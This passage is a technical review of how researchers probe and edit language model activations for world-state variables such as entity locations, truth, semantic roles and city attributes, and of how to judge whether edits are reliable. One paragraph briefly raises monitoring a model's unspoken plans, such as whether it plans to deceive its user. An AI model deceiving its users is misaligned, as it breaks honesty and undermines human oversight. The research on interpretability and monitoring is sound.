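Kim and Schuster's test examines a model's output and doesn't use a probe. GPT-3 (2020) and Flan-T5 (2022) mostly repeated the opening description. A GPT-3.5 model from 2022 did better, and after seven changes to a box it still gave the full contents correctly in more than a quarter of cases. Kim and Schuster also fine-tuned the older T5 model on the task, which made it nearly perfect. Its accuracy fell only slightly with new object names but substantially when the phrasing was new too, so testing it with only new names would have overestimated what it had learned.

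GPT-3.5 had trained on a lot of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suspected that this made the difference. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) supported the idea with further models, again counting separately the boxes that no operation had touched. But the box texts resemble a program. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, instead used short stories in which somebody tidies a room and moves up to four objects between places such as a drawer and a bag. A model was scored as correct if it gave a higher probability to a continuation in which the object is picked up from the right place than to one in which it is picked up from a wrong place. People chose correctly 79.3% of the time. Pythia, a series of models from 2023, reached human level at 410 million weights,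 far fewer than the billions that the box task had seemed to require.

Drożdż and Heilbron also replaced the objects with invented words such as "pothlard" or unlikely things such as a volcano. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points, which is good evidence against the names confound. Tokens that state the answer are a bigger worry. In several of the published examples, the wrong continuation names a place that the story never mentions, so a model could reject it just by detecting which place words had appeared. The result for the smallest models depends on this test. Two models from 2024 with 70 and 72 billion weights were also nearly perfect when they had to produce the place themselves, which this shortcut doesn't explain. The role of code remains unclear, because the Pythia models were trained on code too.

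In May 2026, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined the internal states of models that can do the box task. At the last word before the answer, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B, a 2023 model, detected with almost 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the prompt asked about (chance is 50%). Probes for the location of every object mentioned in the text stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%). The model apparently keeps no running record of all seven boxes and instead collects the relevant facts when it reaches the question. If models process stories the same way, there may be no stored location for a researcher to edit until the text requires one.

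### Geography from word statistics

Tests on place names show how much a probe can recover from word associations alone. A static word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word the same way in every sentence. It is computed from the words that tend to occur near that word in a large collection of text. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that static vectors often predicted the coordinates of cities and countries with smaller errors than BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, though typical errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. In a task about country borders, static vectors reached 84.9%, well above their 49% on a control task.

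Gurnee and Tegmark read the locations of 39,585 places from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran their experiment. Averaging the static vectors of the words in each place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which don't confuse places that share a name, reached 0.79 on the places they covered. On the same places, the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 reached about 0.9, and its median error was about 760 kilometres, against 2,450.

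Most of this accuracy comes from identifying the right country. A predictor that gives every place the average coordinates of its true country gets an R² of 0.96 or more. Countries are easy to recognise from vocabulary; for instance, the vectors of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "centred". When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, the coordinates predicted from every representation, including those from the language models, were less accurate than guessing the continent's average, whereas a map-like representation should do better.

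Removing the words that state the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Barenholtz used stories written by a machine instructed to convey one of twelve emotions without naming it. Averaged static vectors still identified the emotion in 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for uniform guessing.

So a probe on a language model should at least beat the same probe on static vectors before anyone treats its accuracy as evidence of a world model. This baseline is easier to beat convincingly for a variable like the passport's location, because the static vector for "passport" is identical in every story, and the average of a story's word vectors doesn't change if the drawer and the suitcase trade places. If a probe recovers the location in stories that differ only in this way, the model must have combined the words in context, though it may have tracked only the last place named.

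### Truth, negation and probability

Similar doubts apply to probes that test whether a statement is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two published methods, one that learns from labelled statements and the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues. Both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". In particular, according to *Truth is Universal*, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on statements with "not", such as the statement that Berlin is not the capital of Germany.

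Suppose, for example, that an activation contains two numbers, each either +1 or −1. The first represents whether a statement is true, and the second whether its two names belong together. "Berlin is the capital of Germany" gives (+1, +1) and "Madrid is the capital of Germany" gives (−1, −1), so a probe that adds the two numbers classifies both correctly. Adding "not" reverses the truth of each sentence but leaves the names unchanged, so the activations become (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). The numbers in each pair now add up to zero, and the probe can no longer tell the two sentences apart.

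Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that, for conceptual reasons, these methods would be unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. But a probe's failure on negated sentences doesn't show that the activations lack information about truth. In the example, the first number still has the right value, and a probe trained on both affirmative and negated sentences would find it.

Probability is a related confound, because true statements are often the ones that people write. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) tried to separate the two by training a comparison probe on text with likely or unlikely endings that made no factual claim. This probe was generally poor at sorting true statements from false ones, especially where truth and probability came apart, as they do in many sentences with "not". The study concluded that sufficiently large models represent truth along a linear direction,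 and supported this with edits. Its preferred probe is very simple:

direction = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements.

This limits how much a probe can memorise, but the difference between the averages still includes anything else that differs between the two sets. Later, *Truth is Universal* proposed a classifier that told simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95%. The early failures therefore probably came partly from training on too narrow a set of sentences. Training on a broader set doesn't remove every effect of wording, since Schouten and colleagues could change the output of a truth probe on Llama 2 with strings of random characters.

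### Concepts without roles

Negation changes a sentence's meaning but keeps its names in place. Reversing who does what to whom can even keep every word and change only the order, as in "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor". A method that recovers only the concepts "doctor", "lawyer" and "treat" from the activations can't determine who treated whom.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a recent method for turning activations into words. The method gives every word in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. The most active directions at a given moment form what the method's inventors call a workspace, which some researchers hope to use to monitor a model's unspoken plans. Such a monitor would have to tell whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans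 to deceive the model.

The team trained linear probes on three models to tell whether a given person was acting or being acted upon. The sentences varied in word order and included passives, so a probe couldn't get the answer from position alone. The table gives accuracy at the last token of the sentence, and chance is 50%.

| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
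|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random part as large as the workspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The workspace therefore looks like an unordered set, while the rest of the activation contains the roles. But the high figures come from pairs of people that also occurred in the probe's training data. When the team trained the probe on pairs such as doctor and nurse and tested it on an unseen pair, such as driver and passenger, accuracy on the whole activation fell to about 28%, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the drop to the probe's set-up, because the same drop occurred in every part of the activation. At the token for the person in question, accuracy on new pairs was above chance for the whole activation (59 to 64%) but at chance for the workspace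 (51 to 52%). The results on held-out names support the contrast between the workspace and the whole activation, but they also suggest that much of the near-perfect accuracy was specific to particular pairs.

The team then tried to edit the role. They asked "Who treated someone?" and measured

L = log( P(doctor) / P(lawyer) ).

In one example, L was 8.75 after "The doctor treated the lawyer" and −2.38 after "The lawyer treated the doctor", a gap of 11.13. An edit that only makes "doctor" a more likely answer raises both values equally, so the gap stays the same. An edit to the role itself should narrow the gap, because pushing the doctor towards the acting role should raise L more after the sentence in which the doctor was treated. The team measured how much the gap narrowed and averaged the result over pushes in both directions.

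In Gemma-3-12B, pushing along the fitted role direction moved L by 0.94 one way and 0.99 the other, while a random vector of the same length moved it by 0.01, so by this measure the edit worked very well. But the gap narrowed no more than when the team used the direction for someone not in the sentence, such as a chef. The edit changed which person the model named, but apparently not which person it treated as acting.

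This negative result is weaker than it looks because the edits may not have been strong enough to reach the roles. When the team checked their editing method by trying to swap one person for another, such as the doctor for a nurse, the swap had almost no effect in any of the models. Deleting the ten most active workspace directions at the person's token reduced Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while the model still correctly answered 92% of questions about which person fitted a professional description. The same deletion caused no damage specific to roles in the other two models. So in at least one model, something in the workspace matters for roles even though the probes couldn't detect them there.

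### When the test shares the probe's confound

The role edit looked successful at first because the vector made "doctor" more likely, and "doctor" was the expected answer. An edit built from a probe that only detects the word "drawer" could likewise pass a test that ends in "The passport is in the", because it could make "drawer" more likely without changing the location the model represents. The same confound would then affect both the probe and the test. Comparing the edit with random vectors doesn't reveal the problem, since they affect neither the word nor the location.

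The box task provides a subtler case. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* trained probes on CodeLlama-13B to read whether an object was in a box, had been there until an operation removed it, or had never been there. The probes could read this information at both the object's name and the box number. Erasing it at the box number did not change how the model treated the removed object. Erasing it at the object's name in the early layers made the model list the removed object among the box's contents again, as an edit to the world state should.

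Yet the model had marked the word "jar" as something to avoid for every box, rather than recording that the jar was gone from Box 2. The original dataset can't reveal the difference, because it has only one object of each kind, so avoiding "jar" everywhere always gives the right answer. The team therefore wrote prompts in which a hat is in Box 3 and an instruction removes "the hat" from Box 0, where there is none. Box 3 should still contain its hat, but the mark suppressed the word "hat" in 84% of cases in CodeLlama-13B and 49% in Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. Erasing the mark restored the word in about two thirds of these failures in CodeLlama and three fifths in Llama.

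Testing with new object names would probably not have exposed this, since the model can mark any name in the same way. The team found it by working out what rule the model might be following and then writing texts in which that rule gives the wrong answer about the world.

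## Changing one variable while the others stay fixed

Even a probe that detects a fact about the world may be detecting several, because related facts tend to appear together in natural text. A letter home from Tokyo usually mentions Japan, Japanese and yen, while a letter from Lyon mentions France, French and euros. If a researcher compares such letters to find a direction for the country, the result will probably include the currency and the language as well. Unlike the wording confounds discussed above, currency and language are real features of the described world, so an edit that changes them along with the country can produce sensible text, which makes the mixture easy to miss.

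### Two variables that usually agree

Suppose an activation holds two variables along separate directions,

h = A·a + B·b,

where a and b are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A is +1 if the writer is in France and −1 if the writer is in Japan. B is +1 if the writer pays in euros and −1 if in yen. Each value occurs equally often, and A and B agree in 90% of passages. In the other 10%, for example, someone in Japan is paying a French hotel bill in euros.

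The researcher subtracts the average activation for Japan from the average for France. Among writers in France, B averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so their average activation is a + 0.8b. For writers in Japan it is −a − 0.8b. The difference is 2a + 1.6b, and adding it to a passage with A = B = −1 gives

(−1 + 2)a + (−1 + 1.6)b = a + 0.6b.

The edit changes the country as intended, but it also flips the sign of the currency. In a passage where someone in Japan pays in euros, the same edit raises B from 1 to 2.6, a value that no real passage produces.

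The right edit is 2a. The researcher could find it by comparing only writers who pay in the same currency, but this requires a label for the currency and enough exceptions to the usual pattern. Ten such variables with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and some of these never occur, such as being in Japan but outside Asia.

Training a classifier instead of subtracting averages doesn't always solve the problem. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can give weight to a correlated variable even when the target variable alone would classify every example correctly. Their proof covers classifiers whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples, and it applies when the correlated variable also classifies those examples correctly. Ordinary training converges toward such classifiers under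 mild conditions.

A variation on the example shows why this happens. Let the activations be (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) when the variables agree, and (2, −1) and (−2, 1) when they don't. A probe that reads only A makes no errors, but its nearest examples are 0.5 from the boundary. A probe that reads 0.8a + 0.6b makes no errors either, and every example is at a distance of 1:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1 and 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.

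Training therefore favours the mixed direction, although it gains no accuracy.

Mixed directions also make successful edits hard to interpret. In the original example, the difference between the averages for the two currencies is 1.6a + 2b, and adding it also flips both variables. If the two edits have the same effect on the output, the researcher can't tell whether the model used the country or the currency. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) discusses this problem as the Rashomon effect, in which several explanations account for the same behaviour equally well.

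### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to score edits on both aims. *Completeness* is how fully an edit changes the variable it targets, and *selectivity* is how far it leaves other variables unchanged. (Hewitt and Liang used "selectivity" for a property of probes, which is a different measure.) To estimate both, the team trained *validation probes* on separate data from the probes behind the edits, and compared their outputs before and after each edit:

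completeness = 1 − δ(p, p*)

selectivity = 1 − δ(q_after, q_before) / m

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

Here p is the validation probe's output for the target variable after the edit, and p* is the output that a perfect edit would produce. The letter q stands for the output of a probe for another variable, and m is the largest possible change in q. The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. If there are several other variables, their selectivities are averaged.

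Suppose an edit is meant to change a writer's location to France, and afterwards the probe gives France a probability of 90%, so completeness is 0.9. If the currency probe's probability for yen falls from 80% to 40%, δ is 0.4 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 0.5. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is then about 0.64. The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

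### Removing a concept or replacing it

*Concept removal* deletes the information about a variable, while a *counterfactual edit* inserts a different value, as the Othello edits did. After a perfect removal, the validation probe should give all k possible values the same probability. Canby and colleagues multiply the distance between the probe's output and this uniform distribution by k/(k − 1), so that completeness still ranges from 0 to 1.

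They compared six methods on BERT, using Wikipedia sentences with the verb blanked out. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the target variable is whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, which determines whether the verb should be "locks" or "lock". The other variable is whether the noun just before the blank ("keys") is singular or plural, which shouldn't affect the verb. They built the edits from data that kept the natural correlation between the two variables, because researchers often can't remove it, but used balanced data for the validation probes.

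Two of the methods remove the concept. INLP is the iterative nullspace projection described earlier, and RLACE finds a subspace to delete by training a projection against a classifier. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the activation to the other side of their boundaries. The remaining three adjust the activation until a nonlinear probe predicts the other value, much as in the first Othello experiment, and limit how far each number can move. The table gives scores at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

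| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | counterfactual, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | counterfactual, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

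For every method, stronger edits generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. No method was reliable at all layers. The nonlinear edits scored highest in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable edits tended to have a larger effect on the output. Without an edit, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one 98.6% of the time. After AlterRep edits of most strengths, it almost never did.

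AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, which makes the gap between their results striking. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal is the wrong kind of edit. Changing a subject from singular to plural can produce an activation that matches a real sentence, but removing its number can't, because every English subject has a grammatical number. This explanation fits a story less well, because a text can leave the passport's location open, so an activation without a location could match real input. But equal probabilities would then be the wrong target, because a reader who doesn't know where a passport is still thinks a drawer more likely than an oven.

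Removing a concept can also badly damage a classifier that doesn't use it. Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept being removed, so removal should have made no difference. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other without relying on negation words such as "nobody", which often appear in contradictions. Repeatedly removing the negation concept reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% when the concept was correlated with what the classifier was predicting.

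*Amnesic probing* removes a concept and takes a drop in performance as evidence that the model used it. This test would have given the wrong answer in these cases. Stopping the removal early isn't safe either. Kumar and colleagues used a synthetic dataset where the concept and the correct label agreed in 80% of examples, and checked the classifier at the point where its accuracy dropped. Changing the concept in the text now shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, so the removal had made the classifier depend on a concept it had previously ignored.

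Canby and colleagues reply that such criticisms rest on tests of linear removal and may not apply to counterfactual edits. Their results only partly support this. Both removal methods were more selective than any of the counterfactual edits, whose advantage came entirely from completeness. Even AlterRep, with a selectivity of 0.72, clearly disturbed the other noun's number.

This experiment had two binary grammatical variables, far fewer than a described world has. With more variables, an average can hide serious damage to one of them. If an edit to the passport's location completely reverses who owns the suitcase but leaves 19 other measured variables unchanged, its selectivity is 0.95. Damage to unprobed variables doesn't affect the score.

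### Six facts about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested edits with more variables and scored them by the model's answers instead of by probes. The benchmark includes 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

In one test, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of" while the researcher replaces part of the activation at "Paris" with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If that part holds the continent, the answer should become "Asia". With the same replacement, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The *Cause* score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended, and the *Iso* score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is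 the average of the two.

The table gives overall scores for Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, across all five kinds of entity.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, also trained to keep other attributes fixed | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These results are weaker than they look, because an edit that changed nothing would average about 50%, with a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 100%. Replacing the whole activation and using the sparse autoencoder both averaged less than that. Replacing a larger part of the activation generally raised Cause but lowered Iso, the same trade-off seen in BERT.

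Without the extra training, a replacement meant to change the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. The extra training reduced most side effects, but it couldn't separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The other supervised methods also separated these pairs poorly.

Country and language may be hard to separate because a city's country affects which language its people speak. If Paris were in Japan, its people would probably speak Japanese, so a model that changes the language along with the country could be making a correct inference. This is an error only if the answer key keeps the language fixed. The benchmark's answer key also keeps Paris in Europe after moving it to Japan, which is impossible. Such an inference can't explain the failure to separate latitude from longitude, because a city's latitude doesn't determine its longitude. The model may store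 the two together, or the methods may have been unable to separate them.

Scoring selectivity therefore depends on deciding what else should change after an edit. Canby and colleagues avoided this decision because the grammatical number of one noun implies nothing about that of another.

### An edit that needs no probe

If correlations in a probe's training data cause much of the trouble, one remedy is to do without the probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, introduced a method called HDMI (Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention) that uses the model's own scores for the next word. The researcher names the word that the model prefers, such as "is", and the word that it should prefer after the edit, such as "are". The method then adjusts the activation in small steps to increase

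margin = score("are") − score("is").

At the last layer, the score of a word is w · h plus a constant, where w is a fixed vector for that word. Each step therefore moves the activation in the direction w_are − w_is. Lowering the score of "is" matters as well as raising the score of "are". In Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, completeness was 0.94 when the method did both, but 0.74 when it only raised the score of the new word.

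On the same kind of Wikipedia sentences that Canby and colleagues used, HDMI was more reliable than the older methods.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Llama-3-8B: selectivity | Llama-3-8B: reliability | Pythia-70M: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

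HDMI also did well on most of a further set of grammatical tests, although its selectivity on Llama-3-8B was only 0.47 in one of them. The variable that had to stay fixed in these tests was which kind of preposition had come last. An edit to number or gender is unlikely to change that, and several methods achieved perfect selectivity.

This success probably wouldn't carry over to a world variable. The team checked its edits only with validation probes, and the choice between "is" and "are" is almost the same thing as grammatical number, whereas the word "drawer" is distinct from the passport's location. The team also made most of its edits at the last layer, after which no layers remain to compute the other consequences of a new location.

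Using a version of the method for editing longer texts, Khorasani and colleagues asked for "her" instead of "his" in a sentence about a boy who took his own bag. The model wrote "her" and began the next sentence with "She", but the subject was still "the boy". They describe the gender variable as completely changed, yet the text now refers to the same person as both male and female.

### Variables the model may not keep

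An edit can also fail because the model doesn't represent the variable at all. Davies and Khakzar point out that researchers can't know in advance which properties a model represents. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, approached this problem with *state abstraction*, a theory from reinforcement learning about which details of a situation an agent can ignore. For example, someone who only has to count the objects in each box can forget which objects they are, but then can't say what the boxes will contain after an instruction to move the key.

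An abstraction φ maps each state s to a simpler state φ(s), and how much it can leave out depends on its purpose.

| Purpose | Two states may have the same abstraction only if |
|---|---|
| Predicting what happens next | each action has the same immediate reward and the same chances of leading to each next abstract state |
| Comparing actions | each action has the same long-term value in both |
| Choosing an action | the best action is the same in both |

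In their task, a language model has to rearrange objects in a row of containers by moving left or right and picking objects up or putting them down. Llama2-13B, a 2023 model, reached the desired arrangement 3% of the time with two examples in its prompt and 88% of the time after fine-tuning. The researchers trained probes on the activation from which the model predicts its next action. A score of 0 means the probe did no better than guessing from the frequencies of the answers, and 100 means it was always right.

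| Variable | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Where each object is now | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| Which objects are within reach | 44.0 | 90.9 |
| Which object to handle next | 11.6 | 79.6 |
| Where to go for the next step | 17.5 | 91.7 |

Fine-tuning mostly strengthened the variables that help to choose an action, and the full map of objects remained almost unreadable. When the researchers changed the task so that the model also had to paint objects, probes could partly read whether a nearby object still lacked a given colour (37.7, up from 0). Li, Cao and Cheung argue that Othello can't reveal this kind of selection, because the set of legal moves determines most of the board. A network that kept only what it needed to predict legal moves would still seem to have a full model of the board.

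The study used only probes, but it suggests that editing an object's location at the last token may change a direction that later layers don't use. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model ignores locations. Checking that validation probes are accurate before making any edit, as Canby and colleagues did, would reveal this problem.

The model hadn't lost the locations altogether, though. Probes scored 95.7 when they read the vectors at the objects' names, probably in part because the prompt lists each object with its container. This fits earlier evidence that models store information at the words it concerns and retrieve it when a question requires it. An edit to the passport's location might therefore work at "passport" or "suitcase" but fail at the end of the story.

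The model may also retrieve something less specific than a location. When Maria asks whether they have everything, Tom's answer may depend only on whether the passport is packed. Changing "suitcase" to "backpack" should then have little effect on his answer, while changing it to "drawer" could reverse the answer.

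## Whether an edit changed the world state or disturbed the language

Suppose the passport story stops before Tom moves anything, and the prompt continues with "The passport is in the". A researcher edits the passport's location from "drawer" to "suitcase" and looks at the next word.

| | "drawer" | "suitcase" | All other words | log( P(drawer) / P(suitcase) ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
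| After an edit that disturbs the model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| After an edit that changes the state | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |

"Drawer" loses 0.4 after both edits, so a researcher who reports only the fall in the old answer can't tell the two edits apart. After the first edit, the lost probability goes to words that fit neither location, which suggests that the model no longer handles the passage well. After the second, it goes to the new location, as expected if the edit changed the world state. The log-odds in the last column, a common measure in this field, can also mislead, because the first edit moves them halfway to the target without making "suitcase" any more likely.

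Real results are rarely this clear. If an edit leaves "drawer" with a probability of 0.3, "suitcase" with 0.4 and all other words combined with 0.3, the researcher needs to know how much of that change any edit of the same size would have caused.

### Controls

The usual control is a random vector of the same length as the edit. If adding random vectors also reduces the probability of "drawer" from 0.6 to 0.2, the effect is not specific to the chosen direction. This control is fairly easy to pass, since a random vector has no particular connection with either word.

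A more demanding control is an edit towards a wrong target. The researcher uses the same method to move the ticket instead of the passport, or to move the passport to the cupboard. Neither edit should make "suitcase" the likely answer. A third control is an edit that should do nothing, such as replacing an activation with one from another story in which the passport is also in the drawer. Any change in the output then comes from the procedure. The synonym swaps in the study of Winograd schemas by Yamakoshi and colleagues were a control of this kind.

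Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, used a similar set of controls on a network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. The network is not a language model, but its predictions can be checked against exact answers from a simulator. To change one object's velocity, they edited the network's 192-number state once, along only four directions, and let the network predict the next 12 steps unaided. They first checked that the network predicted the correct path when it observed the new velocity, because otherwise a failed edit could have been due to the network's poor predictions rather than the editing method.

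The edit met all the criteria in two of three newly trained networks, which was the standard set in advance. Random edits of equal size passed in none. But edits to an object's position failed the specificity controls. An edit that improved the predicted path did not count as a success if random or wrongly targeted edits did about as well.

### Fluency

A direct sign of disturbed language is that the text gets worse. Researchers usually measure this with *perplexity*, which for a text of n tokens is

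exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 20 means the scoring model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If a separate, unedited model assigns much higher perplexity to the edited model's continuations, the edit has probably changed more than the passport's location.

Perplexity has to be compared with a baseline, as Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) found in *Intervention Lens* when they turned edited vectors back into text. They encoded short biographies as single vectors, edited the vectors to change the person's gender, and trained an inverter to recover a text from each one. The inverter guesses a text, encodes it, compares the result with the target vector and revises the guess, repeating this several times. Readers of the recovered texts, called *string counterfactuals*, can see what else the edit changed.

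| Text | Perplexity according to Mistral-7B | Perplexity according to GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 22.62 | 104.67 |
| Recovered from unedited vectors | 18.17 | 52.58 |
| Gender erased (LEACE) | 18.82 | 53.42 |
| Gender switched (MiMiC) | 18.29 | 51.55 |
| Gender switched with a stronger push (MiMiC+) | 19.14 | 48.84 |

The edits had little effect on fluency compared with the inverter's output without an edit (second row). That output was already simpler and more predictable than the originals, which is why the edits seem to have improved the writing.

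Human raters mostly agreed, although they found the original texts more readable than the versions edited from female to male. They also confirmed that the MiMiC edits worked, judging 82% of the subjects to be men after a female-to-male edit, compared with 3% for the original texts. More surprisingly, erasing gender from the women's biographies raised the share of subjects they took to be men from 11% to 66%, and they called only 8% unclear.

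Fluent text can still describe the wrong world. In one example, Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer selected for an honour for 2017 and 2018, became Ms. Wax, selected in 2016, with a practice that included family law. Some of these changes may come from the inverter, but perplexity would not reveal them whatever their source. The method also shows the text that the inverter produces from an edited vector, which may differ from what a language model would write after the same edit.

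### Regenerating a sentence with the same noise

A language model usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so it can continue the same story in two different ways without any edit. Comparing a continuation from before an edit with one from after it therefore mixes the effect of the edit with chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) removes the effect of chance by using the same randomness for both continuations.

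They use a standard way to draw a random word. For every word w in the vocabulary, draw a random number u(w) from the Gumbel distribution, for example by computing −log(−log r) with r uniform between 0 and 1. Then choose the word with the highest

score(w) + u(w).

This picks each word with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. All the randomness is now in the numbers u(w), so a researcher can edit the model, reuse the same numbers, and see what the edited model would have written.

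For the passport prompt, the logarithms of the probabilities can serve as scores. Suppose the noise is 0.5 for "drawer" and 0.9 for "suitcase", and low for everything else. Before the edit the totals are

−0.51 + 0.5 = −0.01 for "drawer" and −1.61 + 0.9 = −0.71 for "suitcase",

so the model writes "drawer". If the edit swaps the two probabilities, the totals become −1.11 and 0.39, and it writes "suitcase". If the edit only nudges the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.25, the totals are −0.10 and −0.49, and the word stays "drawer". In general, the chosen word can change only to one whose probability the edit raised by a larger factor than it raised that of the original word.

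The method also works on existing text. The researcher randomly samples from the noise values that would have made the unedited model write exactly that text, then runs the edited model with the sampled values.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects. They had GPT2-XL, a 2019 model, and LLaMA3-8b, a 2024 model, continue the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences. One edit changed GPT2-XL's weights to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Hardly any of the sentences were about museums or koalas, so a perfect edit would have left them almost unchanged. The regenerated sentences differed from the originals by an edit distance of 10–15%. Edit distance is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. These two edits were the most precise of those tested,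 which also included steering and instruction tuning.

About every seventh word changed, which means that an edit to one fact can slightly shift predictions about everything else. The edit need not have changed each of those words directly, though, because once one word differs, the model is predicting from a different text, and small differences accumulate.

The team then regenerated 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The new sentences often changed in other ways too. In one original sentence, a Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308; in the new version, Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The new date looks like a side effect, but the new founder might be a reasonable consequence of the edit, since a pope is a more plausible founder for an institution in Rome. The noise method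 finds both kinds of change but doesn't distinguish between them.

The results, including the 54.6%, also depend partly on a convention, the choice of Gumbel noise. One could instead sample by giving each word a stretch of a line as long as its probability and picking a random point. The probabilities would be the same, but the word that an edit would have produced would depend on the order of the words along the line. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise is the only option if the model adds independent noise from one distribution to every score, but they acknowledge that language models don't require this assumption.

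A researcher could regenerate the rest of the passport story after an edit. A sentence about Maria's newspaper should stay mostly the same, while one in which Tom reaches for the passport should change.

### Activations that no text produces

Even if an edit passes all these checks, the model may have arrived at "suitcase" through a computation it never uses on real text. This can happen when the edit creates an *off-distribution activation*, one unlike any the model produces on real input.

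Such activations are easy to create. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that three common methods all shifted activations away from the natural ones: adding a difference between averages, as in the binding experiments of Feng and Steinhardt; rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder; and swapping subspaces found by a version of distributed alignment search.

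This is harmless if later layers ignore the shift. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, then any vector v with Wv = 0 makes no difference to it, because W(h + v) = Wh. Other shifts are harmful because they switch on a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that stays inactive on real input. The paper gives a small example, relabelled here for the passport. An activation has four numbers, and the network says "suitcase" if the sum of three units is positive and "drawer" otherwise:

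u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real "suitcase" text: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | suitcase |
| Real "suitcase" text: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | suitcase |
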